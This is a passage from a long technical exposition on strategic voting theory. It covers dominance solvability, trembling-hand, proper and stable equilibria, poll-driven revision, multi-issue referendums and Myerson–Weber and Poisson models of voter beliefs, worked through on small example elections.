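After the first round, only voter 5 might still vote for *d*. The other four votes go to three candidates, so one of them gets at least two votes and *d* cannot win. Voter 5 therefore gives up *d* in the second round, and the others give up whichever of *a*, *b* and *c* they like least. That leaves *c* with at most one vote, so *c* cannot win either. In the third round, everybody votes for whichever of *a* and *b* they prefer, and *a*, the Condorcet winner, wins three to two. If all five had voted truthfully, *a* and *b* would have tied.

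### How much agreement plurality needs

The example works because the voters largely agree on which candidates are bad. With three candidates, let *q* be the largest share of voters who agree on which one is worst. Dhillon and Lockwood prove that the election is dominance-solvable if *q* is above 2/3. The candidate these voters rank last then gets less than a third of the vote and cannot win, which leaves a contest between the other two. If *q* is exactly 2/3, the election is still solvable unless everybody else ranks that candidate first.

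With *n* voters, the election is not solvable if *q* is at or below

*1 − (1 + ⌈(n + 1)/3⌉)/n* for odd *n*, or *1 − ⌈(n + 2)/3⌉/n* for even *n*,

where ⌈*x*⌉ means *x* rounded up. Both expressions approach 2/3 as *n* grows. With more than three candidates, the voters need to agree at every stage: when *k* candidates remain, it is enough that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters share a worst one. Four out of five did so at both stages of the example, which beats 3/4 and then 2/3.

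In the divided election, six of the eleven voters rank *c* last, so *q* is 6/11. The lower threshold for eleven voters is also 6/11, and the election is not solvable. Deletion stops after one round because every remaining ballot is the best reply to some combination of the other voters' remaining ballots. For instance, a supporter of *a* should vote *b* if the others give four votes each to *b* and *c* and two to *a*, and the ballots left after round one allow that split. Eight of the eleven would have to rank *c* last to guarantee a solution. Seven would not be enough if the other four all ranked *c* first.

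Such agreement is rare if preferences are random. When each voter is equally likely to have any of the six rankings, Dhillon and Lockwood's conditions for a solution hold with probability 0.333 for four voters, 0.059 for ten and 0.003 for twenty. They point out that real voters' preferences are correlated, which makes agreement more likely. But even in the divided election, where *c* is much more unpopular than chance would suggest, it is not unpopular enough to meet the conditions.

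When their conditions hold and the number of voters is odd, the Condorcet winner wins. Solvability alone does not ensure this. In another of their examples, three voters rank the candidates *a, c, b*; *c, a, b*; and *b, c, a*, so *c* is the Condorcet winner. If the first and third voters each prefer a three-way lottery to *c*, both delete the ballot for *c* in the first round. The second voter then faces one vote for *a* and one for *b*, and votes for *a*, their second choice, which wins. De Sinopoli (2000), in *Sophisticated voting and equilibrium refinements under plurality rule*, found that sophisticated voting can miss the Condorcet winner in large electorates too.

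Other voting rules have similar conditions. *Scoring rule voting games and dominance solvability* (Buenrostro, Dhillon and Vida, 2013) shows that for several rules, including Borda and approval voting (where people may vote for as many candidates as they like), enough agreement on either the best or the worst of three candidates makes the vote solvable. *Dominance solvable approval voting games* (2017) shows that an approval vote is solvable, and elects the Condorcet winner, if at most two candidates could win once voters avoid dominated ballots. Moulin found several procedures that are always solvable. One is a series of votes between two options at a time, which is not a one-shot vote.

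### Letting blocs reason instead

Niemi and Frank (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Under the Plurality Procedure*, thought Farquharson's method was too laborious and too often gave no answer. Their alternative for three candidates treats all voters with the same ranking as one bloc. Niemi and Frank start from truthful votes and check whether any bloc could get a result it prefers by switching alone. If one bloc can, it switches, and they check again. If two can, they analyze the game between those two. Sometimes each bloc wants the other to give way, and then the method gives no answer.

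Niemi and Frank compared their method with Farquharson's on 10,000 random electorates, drawing the size of each of the six possible blocs between 0 and 999. Farquharson's method gave an answer in 46 per cent of the electorates and theirs in 80 per cent, and the two methods agreed whenever both gave an answer. Where a Condorcet winner existed, truthful voting elected it about 76 per cent of the time. In the cases each method could settle, Farquharson's elected the Condorcet winner 99 per cent of the time and Niemi and Frank's 97 per cent. They estimated that if deadlocked blocs chose at random, their method would elect the Condorcet winner about 85 per cent of the time overall.

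The divided election is one of the deadlocks. Either half of the majority could defeat *c* by voting for the other half's candidate, but each would prefer that the other half switch. If both halves choose between the two candidates at random, they choose different ones half the time and *c* wins. Niemi and Frank had shown that a Condorcet loser cannot win under their method, but that holds only when the method gives an answer.

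The bloc assumption also requires a lot of coordination, since in a one-shot vote each of *b*'s three supporters marks a ballot alone. *Tacit co-operation in three-alternative non-cooperative voting games* (Felsenthal, Rapoport and Maoz, 1988) tested both methods in experiments and found both lacking.

### The order of deletion

So far every voter has deleted all their dominated ballots at once, but a different order can leave different ballots. Suppose voters 1 and 2 delete *b* first in the unanimous election. Then *a* wins whatever voter 3 does, so voter 3 has no reason to delete *b*, which is now as good a vote as *a*. This changes the surviving ballots but not the winner. Dhillon and Lockwood show that, for plurality, the deletion order never affects whether the vote is solvable or what the solution is, as long as no voter is indifferent between any two results, counting each possible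 tie as a separate result.

When a voter is indifferent between candidates, the order of deletion can affect the result. In an example with five voters, two rank the candidates *a, b, c*, two rank them *b, a, c*, and the fifth wants *c* and is indifferent between *a* and *b*. If all five delete their dominated ballots together, the fifth is left with *c*, and the other four split evenly, so *a* and *b* tie. But if the first four delete *c* before the fifth deletes anything, *c* can no longer win. All three ballots are then equally good for the fifth voter, who deletes none of them, and the result may be *a*, *b* or a tie. Rationality doesn't determine which order the voters should use.

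### What voters have to believe

The first round of deletion is justified by a voter's uncertainty about what the others will do, but later rounds require confidence that the others won't use the deleted ballots. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, examined whether these two requirements are consistent. He assumed that players avoid dominated options, that they all know this, that they all know that they know it, and so on. This assumption is not equivalent to iterated deletion. In some games it does not determine which options to delete, and in others it leads to a contradiction.

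Even in the unanimous election, deleting dominated ballots doesn't settle which ballots each voter keeps. Suppose each voter keeps every ballot that is undominated given what the other two might do, and everyone knows which ballots those are. If all three keep only *a*, nobody is pivotal, so nobody has a reason to exclude *b*. If all three keep both ballots, anyone might be pivotal, so everyone should exclude *b*. The rule is consistent only if two voters keep only *a* and the third keeps both, but nothing determines who the third is. *a* wins in any case. Hillas and Samet (2014) trace the problem to the elimination process itself, because an option that players delete early may no longer be dominated given what they know at the end.

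Brandenburger and colleagues deal with the conflict by giving players layered beliefs. A player has a main hypothesis about the others, a second that they consider infinitely less likely, and perhaps more below that. A voter can then treat irrational ballots as infinitely unlikely without ruling them out. If players are rational in this sense, and the model allows for every belief they might hold, each further level of assuming that the others are rational justifies one more round of deletion. The three-round example above therefore needs two levels: the voters assume that the others are rational, and that the others assume this of them.

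That requirement is demanding but finite. Brandenburger and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, no players can satisfy the infinite series of assumptions in such a model. Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, take this as a sign that iterated deletion requires players to know something about one another beforehand. Keisler and Lee (2011), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, showed that players can satisfy the whole series in other models that are just as rich in beliefs.

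For a one-shot vote, the more ordinary difficulty is that voters have to know one another's rankings. Voter 5 in the example gives up *d* only because they know that the other four rank it last. Committee members might know this about one another, but strangers would need to find it out.

### Why the referendum is out of reach

Deleting dominated ballots doesn't help with the three-issue referendum. Voter 1 cares only about issue 1, so every ballot with a no on issue 1 is dominated, and the same goes for the other voters and their issues. One round of deletion leaves the 64 truthful profiles, including the one that rejects everything. After that, each voter gets the same payoff from all their remaining ballots whatever the others do, so no more ballots can be deleted.

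The ballots in the bad profile, 100, 010 and 001, are in fact weakly dominant, in the sense that no other ballot ever gives the voter a higher payoff. But so is 111. For voter 1,

*u₁(100, b₋₁) = u₁(111, b₋₁)* for every *b₋₁*.

Any test based on the payoffs a ballot could bring its voter must therefore treat voter 1's ballots 100 and 111 alike. If it keeps both, and does the same for the other two voters, the bad profile survives. If it rejects both, it also rejects the profile in which everybody votes 111 and all three issues pass. More elaborate beliefs make no difference, because two ballots with equal payoffs in every case have equal expected payoffs under any probabilities. Having voter 1 imagine being pivotal on issue 2 doesn't help either, because the outcome of that issue affects voter 2's payoff but not voter 1's.

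## Allowing for rare mistakes

A dominated ballot can do harm and can never help, but dominance does not depend on how likely the harm is. In 1975 Selten proposed a test that takes likelihood into account. Suppose each voter intends to cast one ballot but has a small chance of casting any other by mistake, which game theorists call a tremble. Any combination of ballots could then occur, so voters who would otherwise never be pivotal have a reason to prefer one ballot to another. An equilibrium passes if its ballots are still best when trembles are possible but extremely rare.

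Only the error rate goes to a limit. Nobody in the model votes twice, sees anyone else's mistake or learns from it.

### Perfect, proper and stable equilibria

Let *σᵢ(b)* be the probability that voter *i* casts ballot *b*, and let *σ* list these probabilities for all voters. Suppose every ballot has a positive probability. The list is ε-perfect if, for every voter and every pair of ballots *b* and *b′*,

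*uᵢ(b′, σ₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)* implies *σᵢ(b) ≤ ε.*

In an ε-perfect list, no voter casts an inferior ballot with probability above ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such lists as ε goes to zero.

Perfection needs only one pattern of mistakes that supports the equilibrium, and the pattern can be very odd. Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, restricts the patterns by replacing the condition *σᵢ(b) ≤ ε* with

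*σᵢ(b) ≤ ε σᵢ(b′).*

If one mistake is worse for a voter than another, the voter must now make the worse one far less often. The idea is that people take more care to avoid worse mistakes.

In 1986, Kohlberg and Mertens proposed the stronger requirement that a prediction survive every pattern of rare mistakes. A single equilibrium often can't, so they applied the test to sets of equilibria. The test requires each voter *i* to cast each ballot *b* with at least some small probability *ηᵢ(b)*. A closed set *S* of equilibria passes if, for every distance δ > 0, the game still has an equilibrium within δ of *S* whenever these minimum probabilities are small enough. A stable set is one that passes and contains no smaller closed set that does.

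Mertens later added topological conditions. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2015), in *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games*, list three properties of his version of stability that matter for voting. Every game has a stable set. Each stable set is connected and contains only equilibria in undominated ballots. Deleting a dominated ballot produces a smaller game, and every stable set of the original game contains a stable set of the smaller one, so stability respects iterated deletion in any order.

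In the unanimous election, all three concepts leave only the profile in which everybody votes *a*. In the three-issue referendum, none of them rules out the profile that rejects everything, because no voter could do better with a different ballot, whatever mistakes the others make. That profile is therefore a stable set by itself.

### How little perfection removes

De Sinopoli showed in 2000 that under plurality rule with three or more candidates, perfection can rule out the election of at most one candidate, whatever the voters' preferences. Messner and Polborn, who combine trembles with coordination among like-minded voters in *Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (2005), describe that candidate as the Condorcet loser.

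A construction by Obraztsova and colleagues shows why the other candidates can still win. Suppose a candidate would beat some rival in a two-way contest, with at least three voters preferring the rival, and everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer. It takes fewer mistakes to make the race between these two close than to bring anybody else into contention, so no voter wants to switch to a third candidate. In the divided election, *b* can win such a race against *c*, even though *a* is the Condorcet winner. The only candidate who can't win this way is one who would beat nobody in a two-way contest.

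De Sinopoli also found that some perfect equilibria under plurality are not proper, and that sophisticated voting rules out some proper outcomes. An earlier paper, *Strategic stability and non cooperative voting games* (De Sinopoli, 1998), gave examples of proper outcomes that no stable set produces. For almost all payoffs, stable sets agree with sophisticated voting under plurality. Both can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, and both can leave more than two candidates with votes, even in large electorates.

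### When every mistake is equally likely

Obraztsova and colleagues fix one pattern of mistakes, in which each voter casts each unintended ballot with probability ε, independently of other voters. A voter's ballot must be best for every sufficiently small ε. If the voter is already pivotal, mistakes make no difference. If not, the voter finds the smallest number of mistakes that would make them pivotal and weighs only the cases with that number, since cases with more mistakes are much rarer.

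This removes the worst equilibrium in the unanimous election, but adding a third candidate can bring it back. Suppose all three voters now also have the option of *c*, whom they all like least, and their payoffs are 1 for *a*, *v* for *b* and 0 for *c*. All three vote *b*. If one of the others votes *a* by mistake, a voter gains 1 − *v* by having voted *a* as well. If one of the others votes *c* by mistake, a vote for *b* still elects *b*, while a vote for *a* produces a three-way tie worth (1 + *v*)/3. Voting *b* is therefore better if

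*(1 − v) + (1 + v)/3 − v < 0,*

or *v* > 4/5. The voters then all stay with *b*, although all of them prefer *a*, because voting *a* would risk letting *c* in.

Obraztsova and colleagues give a general condition for unanimous votes like this one, which would put the threshold at 2/3 because it treats the three-way tie as a tie between *b* and *c*. With four voters instead of three, the equilibrium disappears at every *v* below 1. If one of the other three voters mistakenly votes for *a*, *b* leads two to one among them, so the fourth voter can force a tie by voting *a*. If the mistaken vote is for *c*, *b* wins whether the fourth voter votes *a* or *b*. It is hard to see why one extra voter should change what reasonable people do so much.

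In the divided election, the question is whether *c* can still win when everyone votes truthfully. Let the payoffs again be 1, *v* and 0 for a voter's first, second and last choice. A supporter of *a* sees two other votes for *a*, three for *b* and five for *c*. Without mistakes *c* wins whatever this voter does. Only three kinds of single mistake make their choice between *a* and *b* matter:

| Mistake by another voter | Number of voters who could make it | Result after voting *a* | Result after voting *b* | Advantage of voting *a* |
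|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes *a* instead of *c* | 5 | *a* and *c* tie | *b* and *c* tie | (1 − *v*)/2 |
| Votes *b* instead of *c* | 5 | *b* and *c* tie | *b* wins | −*v*/2 |
| Votes *b* instead of *a* | 2 | *c* wins | *b* and *c* tie | −*v*/2 |

To first order, voting *a* is therefore better by

*ε[5(1 − v) − 7v]/2,*

which is positive when *v* is below 5/12. The same holds for supporters of *b*, with the names exchanged. The supporters of *c* have no reason to move, since any of them who did would lose *c*'s certain victory. So *c*'s win survives when the majority cares enough about the difference between *a* and *b*. At *v* = 1/4, the advantage of staying with *a* is about ε, or a thousandth of the value of electing one's favourite if one ballot in a thousand goes to each wrong candidate.

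The other 19 ways of splitting the majority three and three do not survive at any *v*. In each of them, somebody votes for their second choice and would do better by voting for their favourite. Option *c* gives the largest total payoff when *v* is below one third. The truthful split survives at all of those values and at some others.

### Which mistakes people make

The figure of 5/12 depends on all wrong ballots being equally likely. Suppose instead that *c*'s supporters make mistakes, split equally between *a* and *b*, and that other voters' mistakes are much rarer. The last row of the table then drops out, the condition becomes 1 − *v* > *v*, and *c*'s victory survives up to *v* = 1/2. Selten's definition requires a profile to survive only one pattern of rare mistakes, so the truthful profile is perfect for all those values.

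Messner and Polborn consider a different accident, in which a vote goes uncounted. If one vote for *c* goes missing, a supporter of *a* can make *b* tie with *c* by voting *b*, while voting *a* would achieve nothing. Each supporter of *b* has the same reason to vote *a*. So if election officials sometimes lose ballots but never misread them, truthful voting, which elects *c*, does not survive as an equilibrium at any positive *v*. This agrees with Messner and Polborn's general result that, with rare uncounted votes, at most two candidates receive votes in equilibrium.

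In all these cases, however rare the mistakes are, the answer still depends on which ones are relatively more common. Voters with no record of earlier elections would have to agree from the start on which mistakes these are. Any one-shot use of the theory raises the question of where this shared belief could come from.

Myerson's condition narrows the patterns a little. A supporter of *c* who ranks *b* last loses more by mistakenly voting *b* than by mistakenly voting *a*, so nearly all of that voter's mistakes must be votes for *a*. Three of *c*'s supporters therefore err toward *a* and two toward *b*. If all five err equally often, *b*'s supporters keep their current votes only when 2(1 − *v*) > 3*v*, or *v* < 2/5. But properness doesn't require equal error rates, and if the two err 1.5 times as often as the three, the threshold rises back to 1/2.

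This equilibrium fails stability, which requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern of rare mistakes. Suppose *c*'s supporters err toward *a* far more often than toward *b*, and everyone else's mistakes are rarer still. A close race between *a* and *c* is then much more likely than one between *b* and *c*, so every majority voter who votes *b* would rather vote *a*. No equilibrium remains near any of the 20 splits. The two equilibria in which all six majority voters back the same candidate survive every pattern, so stability gives no way to choose between *a* and *b*.

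### What stability lets through

Stability does not remove every equilibrium in which *c* is likely to win. Suppose *v* is one half and each of the six majority voters votes for their favourite with probability 0.72 and their second choice with probability 0.28. If the other five do this, both ballots give the sixth the same expected payoff, so nobody gains by voting differently. Candidate *c* then wins about 91 per cent of the time. This equilibrium is stable by itself. De Sinopoli (1999), in *Further remarks on strategic stability in plurality games*, proved that for almost all payoffs, every plurality equilibrium that gives two or more candidates a chance of winning is also stable by itself.

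Concepts stronger than stability can rule out every equilibrium. De Sinopoli showed in the same paper that this happens in some plurality games with quite ordinary payoffs.

Stability can also allow an outcome that is worse for everybody than another possible one. In an example from De Sinopoli and colleagues, all the voters like *a* best, half rank *b* second and the other half rank *c* second. With four voters, two vote *b* and two vote *c*. Any voter who switched, even to *a*, would turn the tie into a win for the candidate they like least. Every voter would therefore strictly lose by switching, whereas the voters in the unanimous election had no reason to cast the ballots they did. Mistakes that are rare enough can't make switching worthwhile, whatever their pattern, so every refinement based on trembles accepts an election in which the unanimous favourite gets no votes.

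Changing the voting rule helps in that example. Under approval voting, voters who avoid dominated ballots all approve *a*, so *a* wins. But De Sinopoli and colleagues also give a five-voter election in which the Condorcet loser, *c*, wins in the only stable outcome under veto. Two voters have payoffs of 3, 0 and 1 for *a*, *b* and *c* respectively, two have 0, 3 and 1, and the fifth has 3, 2 and 0. Iterated deletion leaves two vetoes against *a*, two against *b* and one against *c*, so *c* wins.

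### How many outcomes can remain

De Sinopoli (1998), in *Two results about generic non cooperative voting games with plurality rule*, showed that for almost all payoffs, the number of equilibrium lotteries over the candidates is finite, and any equilibrium that gives several candidates a chance is isolated from the others. Each connected stable set therefore predicts exactly one lottery. This matters when voters can choose at random, because every lottery is then a separate outcome. If a game had infinitely many equilibrium lotteries, a stable set could contain a continuous range of them and give no single prediction.

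Whether the set of equilibrium outcome distributions is generically finite depends on the voting rule. Govindan and McLennan (2001), in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, showed by counterexample that finiteness can fail in general games with three or more players. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta proved finiteness for veto, and for approval voting when at most three candidates have a chance of winning. They left open the case of approval voting when more than three do.

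According to *On the generic strategic stability of Nash equilibria if voting is costly* (De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni, 2005), when voting has a positive cost, plurality games with almost any payoffs have finitely many equilibria, and each one is stable on its own. Stability therefore rules out none of these equilibria, and there can still be many of them.

### Three approval votes

Approval voting's supporters argue that it tends to elect Condorcet winners. Brams and Fishburn proved in 1981 that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some equilibrium in undominated ballots elects that candidate. *Approval Voting* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005) uses three small elections to test whether this result holds under stronger refinements.

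In their first example, two voters value *a*, *b* and *c* at 3, 1 and 0, two value them at 0, 3 and 1, and two at 0, 1 and 3. So *b* is the Condorcet winner and *a* the Condorcet loser. If *b*'s supporters approve both *b* and *c*, and the others approve only their favourites, *c* wins with four approvals. This profile is perfect if the most likely mistake is for a supporter of *c* to approve only *a*. After that mistake *a* and *c* tie, and *b*'s supporters are glad they approved *c*, since otherwise *a* would have won. But a voter who makes this mistake abandons their favourite for their worst candidate and loses more than they would from many other mistakes, so under Myerson's condition it could not be the most likely one.

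Iterated deletion gives a different result, in which everyone approves only their favourite and all three candidates tie. This is the only stable set, and in it the Condorcet loser is as likely to win as the Condorcet winner.

The second example has three voters and four candidates. Each voter has a different favourite, worth 10 to them, and all three rank *d* second, at 3. Of the two remaining candidates, each voter values one at 1 and the other at 0. Although *d* is the Condorcet winner, iterated deletion leaves every voter approving only their favourite, so *d* gets no approvals and the other three tie. All three voters prefer this result to electing *d*, because the lottery over the tied candidates is worth 11/3 to each of them and *d* is worth only 3. The example therefore counts against the Condorcet winner as a standard at least as much as against approval voting.

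The third concerns sincerity, which under approval voting means that anyone who approves a candidate also approves every candidate they like better. One voter values four candidates at 1000, 867, 866 and 0. In a stable equilibrium, this voter approves the first and third but not the second. The other two voters each choose at random between two ballots. One of them always approves the second candidate, so another approval would often bring that candidate level with the first. The third candidate is a safer backup because approving them is less likely to endanger the favourite's win. The advantage is only about half a point out of 1000, but the equilibrium survives small changes in everyone's payoffs. The Condorcet winner wins one time in 64 and the Condorcet loser 31 times in 64. Under plurality, the only stable set for the same voters elects the Condorcet winner for certain.

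### Existence and calculation

Every game has at least one equilibrium under Selten's definition, provided players may choose at random and theorists may pick the pattern of mistakes. Obraztsova and colleagues use a version that allows neither, and they found an election with nine voters and six candidates that has no equilibrium under it.

Deciding how to vote is fairly easy in their model if the voter knows how the others intend to vote, and it doesn't require knowing the others' preferences. If one candidate leads alone before the voter's own ballot is counted, and no single vote can improve the result, only four candidates are worth considering: the leader, and the voter's preferred candidate among the runners-up, among those one vote behind the runners-up, and among those two votes behind the runners-up. Obraztsova and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for comparing these four that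 works for almost all payoffs.

In a one-shot vote, nobody knows what the others intend, so voters would have to work it out from preferences, which is much harder. Obraztsova and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given candidate can win in any of these equilibria is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. A small committee could still check every profile.

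### When everybody responds to the same poll

A poll can give voters the expectations they lack. In Weigel and colleagues' model, all voters see the truthful counts and then revise their ballots at the same time, each choosing the best ballot under the belief that the others will rarely make mistakes. If the top two candidates are each at least four votes ahead of all the rest, everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer, and nobody then wants to change their vote. A few mistakes could make the race between the leaders close, but bringing another candidate into contention would take more. The result holds for any number of candidates and for any fixed pattern of mistakes in which every wrong ballot remains possible.

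With three candidates and equally likely mistakes, a two-vote lead over third place is enough. A one-vote lead is enough if the gap between the top two is an even number. For voters with randomly drawn preferences, the probability of settling after one revision is at least 1 − *O*(*N*^(−1/2)), where *N* is the number of voters. The bound on the chance of failure therefore halves when the electorate quadruples. If two candidates are each more popular than all the rest, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially.

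These results apply when mistakes are rare enough for the size of the electorate, and Weigel and colleagues do not claim that one error rate works for all sizes. In an electorate of 100,000 with one mistake per thousand ballots, there will be about 100 mistakes, so an argument that relies on one mistake being far more likely than two no longer applies.

Close contests for second place can go wrong even in small electorates. In one example, the truthful counts for *a*, *b* and *c* are 4, 3 and 2. The supporters of *c* switch to *b*, while *b*'s supporters, who like *a* almost as much and fear *c*, switch to *a*. The next count is 7, 2 and 0. Now that *c* has no votes, *b*'s supporters return to *b*, who wins 5 to 4.

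Other elections never settle. One with six voters keeps returning to a three-way tie. Between ties, *b* leads alone for one round and then *a* leads alone for two. For every odd number ℓ ≥ 3, Weigel and colleagues also construct an election with 3(ℓ + 4) voters in which the counts repeat every ℓ rounds but the individual ballots repeat only every 2ℓ rounds. With 27 voters, for example, the counts repeat every five rounds and the ballots every ten.

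Their convergence theorems do not cover the divided election, because *a* and *b* tie for second place. If *v* is below 5/12, everyone keeps voting truthfully and *c* wins. If *v* is above 5/12, all six majority voters switch to their second choice at the same time, which leaves the count at three, three and five. A supporter of *a* who now votes *b* sees three other votes for *a* and only two others for *b*. Whenever one mistake would make her choice matter, she does better by returning to *a*, and *b*'s supporters likewise do better by returning to *b*. So all six switch back, and they keep swapping ballots for ever. The published count never changes, and *c* is ahead in every round.

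### Mistakes on one issue at a time

In a referendum on several issues, a voter marks each issue separately, and someone who gets one mark wrong will not usually get them all wrong. De Sinopoli and Meroni build this into their definition of a tremble.

They go beyond dominance because of an example with two issues and three voters who share the same ranking. The voters most prefer that neither issue passes, then that both pass, then that only issue 1 passes, and least prefer that only issue 2 passes. All three vote no on issue 1 and yes on issue 2 (01 in the notation of the earlier referendum), and they get their worst result. No ballot is dominated, so dominance does not rule out this equilibrium, but ordinary perfection does. If exactly one of the other two makes a mistake, a voter does better with 10 than with 01, whichever wrong ballot the other casts. A voter does better with 01 than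 with 10 only if both of the others make mistakes.

Perfection is less successful when voters have different preferences. Suppose two voters rank the results as neither, only 2, both, only 1, while the third most wants both to pass and always votes 11. The first two vote 01, so issue 2 passes alone, although they could have blocked both issues by voting 00. This profile is perfect if the first two are far likelier to cast 10 than any other wrong ballot. When one of them casts 10, issue 1 passes, and the other votes for issue 2 because she prefers both to only 1. But this requires each of them to be far likelier to get both issues wrong than just one.

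De Sinopoli and Meroni therefore assume that mistakes on different issues are independent. If a voter gets each issue wrong with probability ε, they get both wrong with probability ε². A single mistake on issue 2 is now the most likely way for one of the first two voters to become pivotal on that issue, and when that happens they want it to fail, so they switch to 00 and neither issue passes. The assumption is plausible for slips of the pen, but less so for a voter who copies the wrong party's recommendations or misunderstands which column means yes.

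De Sinopoli and Meroni prove that, among equilibria in which no voter randomises, the ones that survive are exactly those in which everyone votes sincerely issue by issue. This means that on each issue, a voter chooses the decision they prefer, taking the results on all other issues as fixed. Such ballots can produce a result only if, for each issue, a majority prefers that result to the one that differs on that issue alone. They call such a result a local Condorcet winner.

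Small electorates may have no such equilibrium, either because no local Condorcet winner exists or because one voter is pivotal on two issues and can gain by changing both votes together. In one example, a majority prefers passing both issues to every other result, but a single voter who would rather pass neither can block both. If each voter is replaced by three with the same preferences, nobody is pivotal and both issues pass. In electorates built by copying a small one in this way, every local Condorcet winner is an equilibrium result, and these equilibria also survive iterated deletion.

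De Sinopoli and Meroni assume that no voter is indifferent between any two results. But in the three-issue referendum, voter 1 is indifferent about issues 2 and 3 with everything else fixed, so voting yes or no on them is equally sincere. The profile that rejects all three issues passes this test too.

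## Uncertainty about how the others will vote

Even with trembles, voters are nearly certain of one another's ballots. Real voters seldom know that much, so the bad equilibria may come from assuming that they do. In the unanimous election, for instance, any doubt about the other two *b*-votes gives a voter a reason to vote *a*. In their work on local dominance, Meir and colleagues say that uncertainty only partly solves the problem of too many equilibria. How much it helps depends on whether voters are unsure about turnout, the candidates' popularity, or the reliability of a poll.

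### Guessing which race will be close

A ballot matters only if candidates are nearly tied for first place. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, therefore give voters beliefs about how likely each near-tie is, relative to the others. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, a group that includes both Myerson and Weber, set out the assumptions. Near-ties between two candidates are much likelier than three-way ones. The chance that a ballot moves one candidate past another is proportional to the difference between the votes it gives them. Under plurality, the expected gain from voting for candidate *x* is then proportional to

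*G(x) = Σ p(x, y)[u(x) − u(y)],*

where the sum runs over every other candidate *y*, *p(x, y)* is the perceived chance of a near-tie between *x* and *y*, and *u* is the voter's payoff. A supporter of *a* with payoffs 1, *v* and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* compares

*G(a) = p(a, c) + (1 − v)p(a, b)* with *G(b) = v·p(b, c) − (1 − v)p(a, b).*

These beliefs must also fit the expected result. If *x* has a higher expected total than *y*, a near-tie between *y* and any third candidate must be far less likely than one between *x* and that candidate. In the model, the ratio of the first probability to the second goes to zero. Myerson (1999) explains in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* that if one of two likely losers does get into a close race, it is much more likely to be the stronger one.

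In a voting equilibrium, the beliefs lead to ballots whose totals justify the beliefs. Myerson and Weber proved that one always exists. An electorate with the divided election's proportions has at least four:

| Candidate with no votes | Share for *a* | Share for *b* | Share for *c* | Near-ties that matter | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 6/11 | 0 | 5/11 | *a* and *c* | *a* |
| *a* | 0 | 6/11 | 5/11 | *b* and *c* | *b* |
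| none | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 | *a* and *c*; *b* and *c* | *c* |
| *c* | 6/11 | 5/11 | 0 | *a* and *b* | *a* |

In the first equilibrium, a supporter of *b* gains *v·p(a, c)* by voting for *a* and almost nothing by voting for *b*, so she votes for *a* if she prefers it to *c*, however little she likes it. The second equilibrium is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. The fourth exists because *c*'s supporters also have second choices, and vote for them if they believe *c* can't win. Forsythe and colleagues study 14 voters split four, four and six, and make the minority indifferent between the two majority candidates, which leaves only the first three kinds of equilibrium.

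In the third equilibrium, the bad one, *a* and *b* are level, and the model doesn't determine which is more likely to catch up with *c*. If voters think the two equally likely, a supporter of *a* compares *p(a, c)* with *v·p(b, c)* and keeps voting for *a* at every *v* below 1. Equally likely mistakes had broken this equilibrium at *v* = 5/12, partly because a supporter of *a* who left out her own ballot saw *a* one vote behind *b*. Here each voter is too small for her own ballot to make that difference, so this kind of uncertainty makes *c*'s victory more secure.

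It needs *a* and *b* to be exactly level. In the altered election, where four voters support *a* and two support *b*, a quarter of *a*'s supporters would have to vote for *b*. They would do so only if they were indifferent between voting for *a* and voting for *b*, which means believing that *b* is 1/*v* times as likely as *a* to catch *c*. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, calls this a "somewhat crazy construction", which seems fair.

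The set of equilibria depends on the voting rule. Forsythe and colleagues find that under approval voting the minority candidate cannot expect a clear victory in any equilibrium. In one equilibrium, all three candidates are close and majority voters are indifferent about approving their second choice. These voters get $1.60 if their favourite wins, $1.20 if their second choice wins and $0.30 if the minority candidate wins, so they are indifferent only if a tie for first has a 9/17 chance of being between the two majority candidates.

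The Myerson–Weber model uses vote shares rather than a growing electorate, and its limit concerns how unlikely some near-ties are compared with others. It also doesn't explain where voters get their first beliefs. Myerson and Weber suggest that repeated public reports during the campaign might lead voters to an equilibrium, and they distinguish campaigning that changes preferences from campaigning that changes only who seems able to win. Meir and colleagues object that the existence proof gives voters no way to find an equilibrium, and that the model requires people to reason well about probabilities. In a first vote without polls, the majority can't determine from the model whether to expect the first row of the table or the third.

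### A random number of voters

In the Poisson games that Myerson developed from 1998 onwards, the chances of near-ties follow from the model instead of being assumed. The number of voters is random, with mean *n*, and the chance that exactly *k* people vote is *e⁻ⁿnᵏ/k!*. Each voter's preferences are drawn independently from a distribution that everybody knows. Under plurality, each candidate's total is then also a Poisson variable, independent of the others, so any combination of totals is possible and every voter has some chance of being pivotal.

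Uncertainty about turnout rules out the equilibrium in which everyone votes *b* in the unanimous election. Suppose a voter expects three others on average, all voting *b*. There is a 5 per cent chance that nobody else turns up and she decides the result alone, and a 15 per cent chance that one other person does and her vote for *a* forces a tie. Voting *a* instead of *b* therefore gains her about 0.12, far more than it would under rare mistakes. The argument works only for votes where turnout is uncertain, so it does not apply to a committee whose members know that there are three of them.

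In large electorates the chance of being pivotal becomes very small. If two candidates expect shares *s₁* and *s₂* of the vote, the likeliest way for them to tie is for both totals to land near *n√(s₁s₂)*. The chance of a tie shrinks roughly as

*exp(−n(√s₁ − √s₂)²).*

With shares of 0.55 and 0.45 and *n* = 1,000, the exponent is about −5 and the expression is about 0.0067. The exact chance of a tie also includes a factor that shrinks more slowly as *n* grows, and this lowers the chance to roughly one in 12,000. With 10,000 expected voters, the exponent is about −50 and the chance of a tie is below one in 10²⁴.

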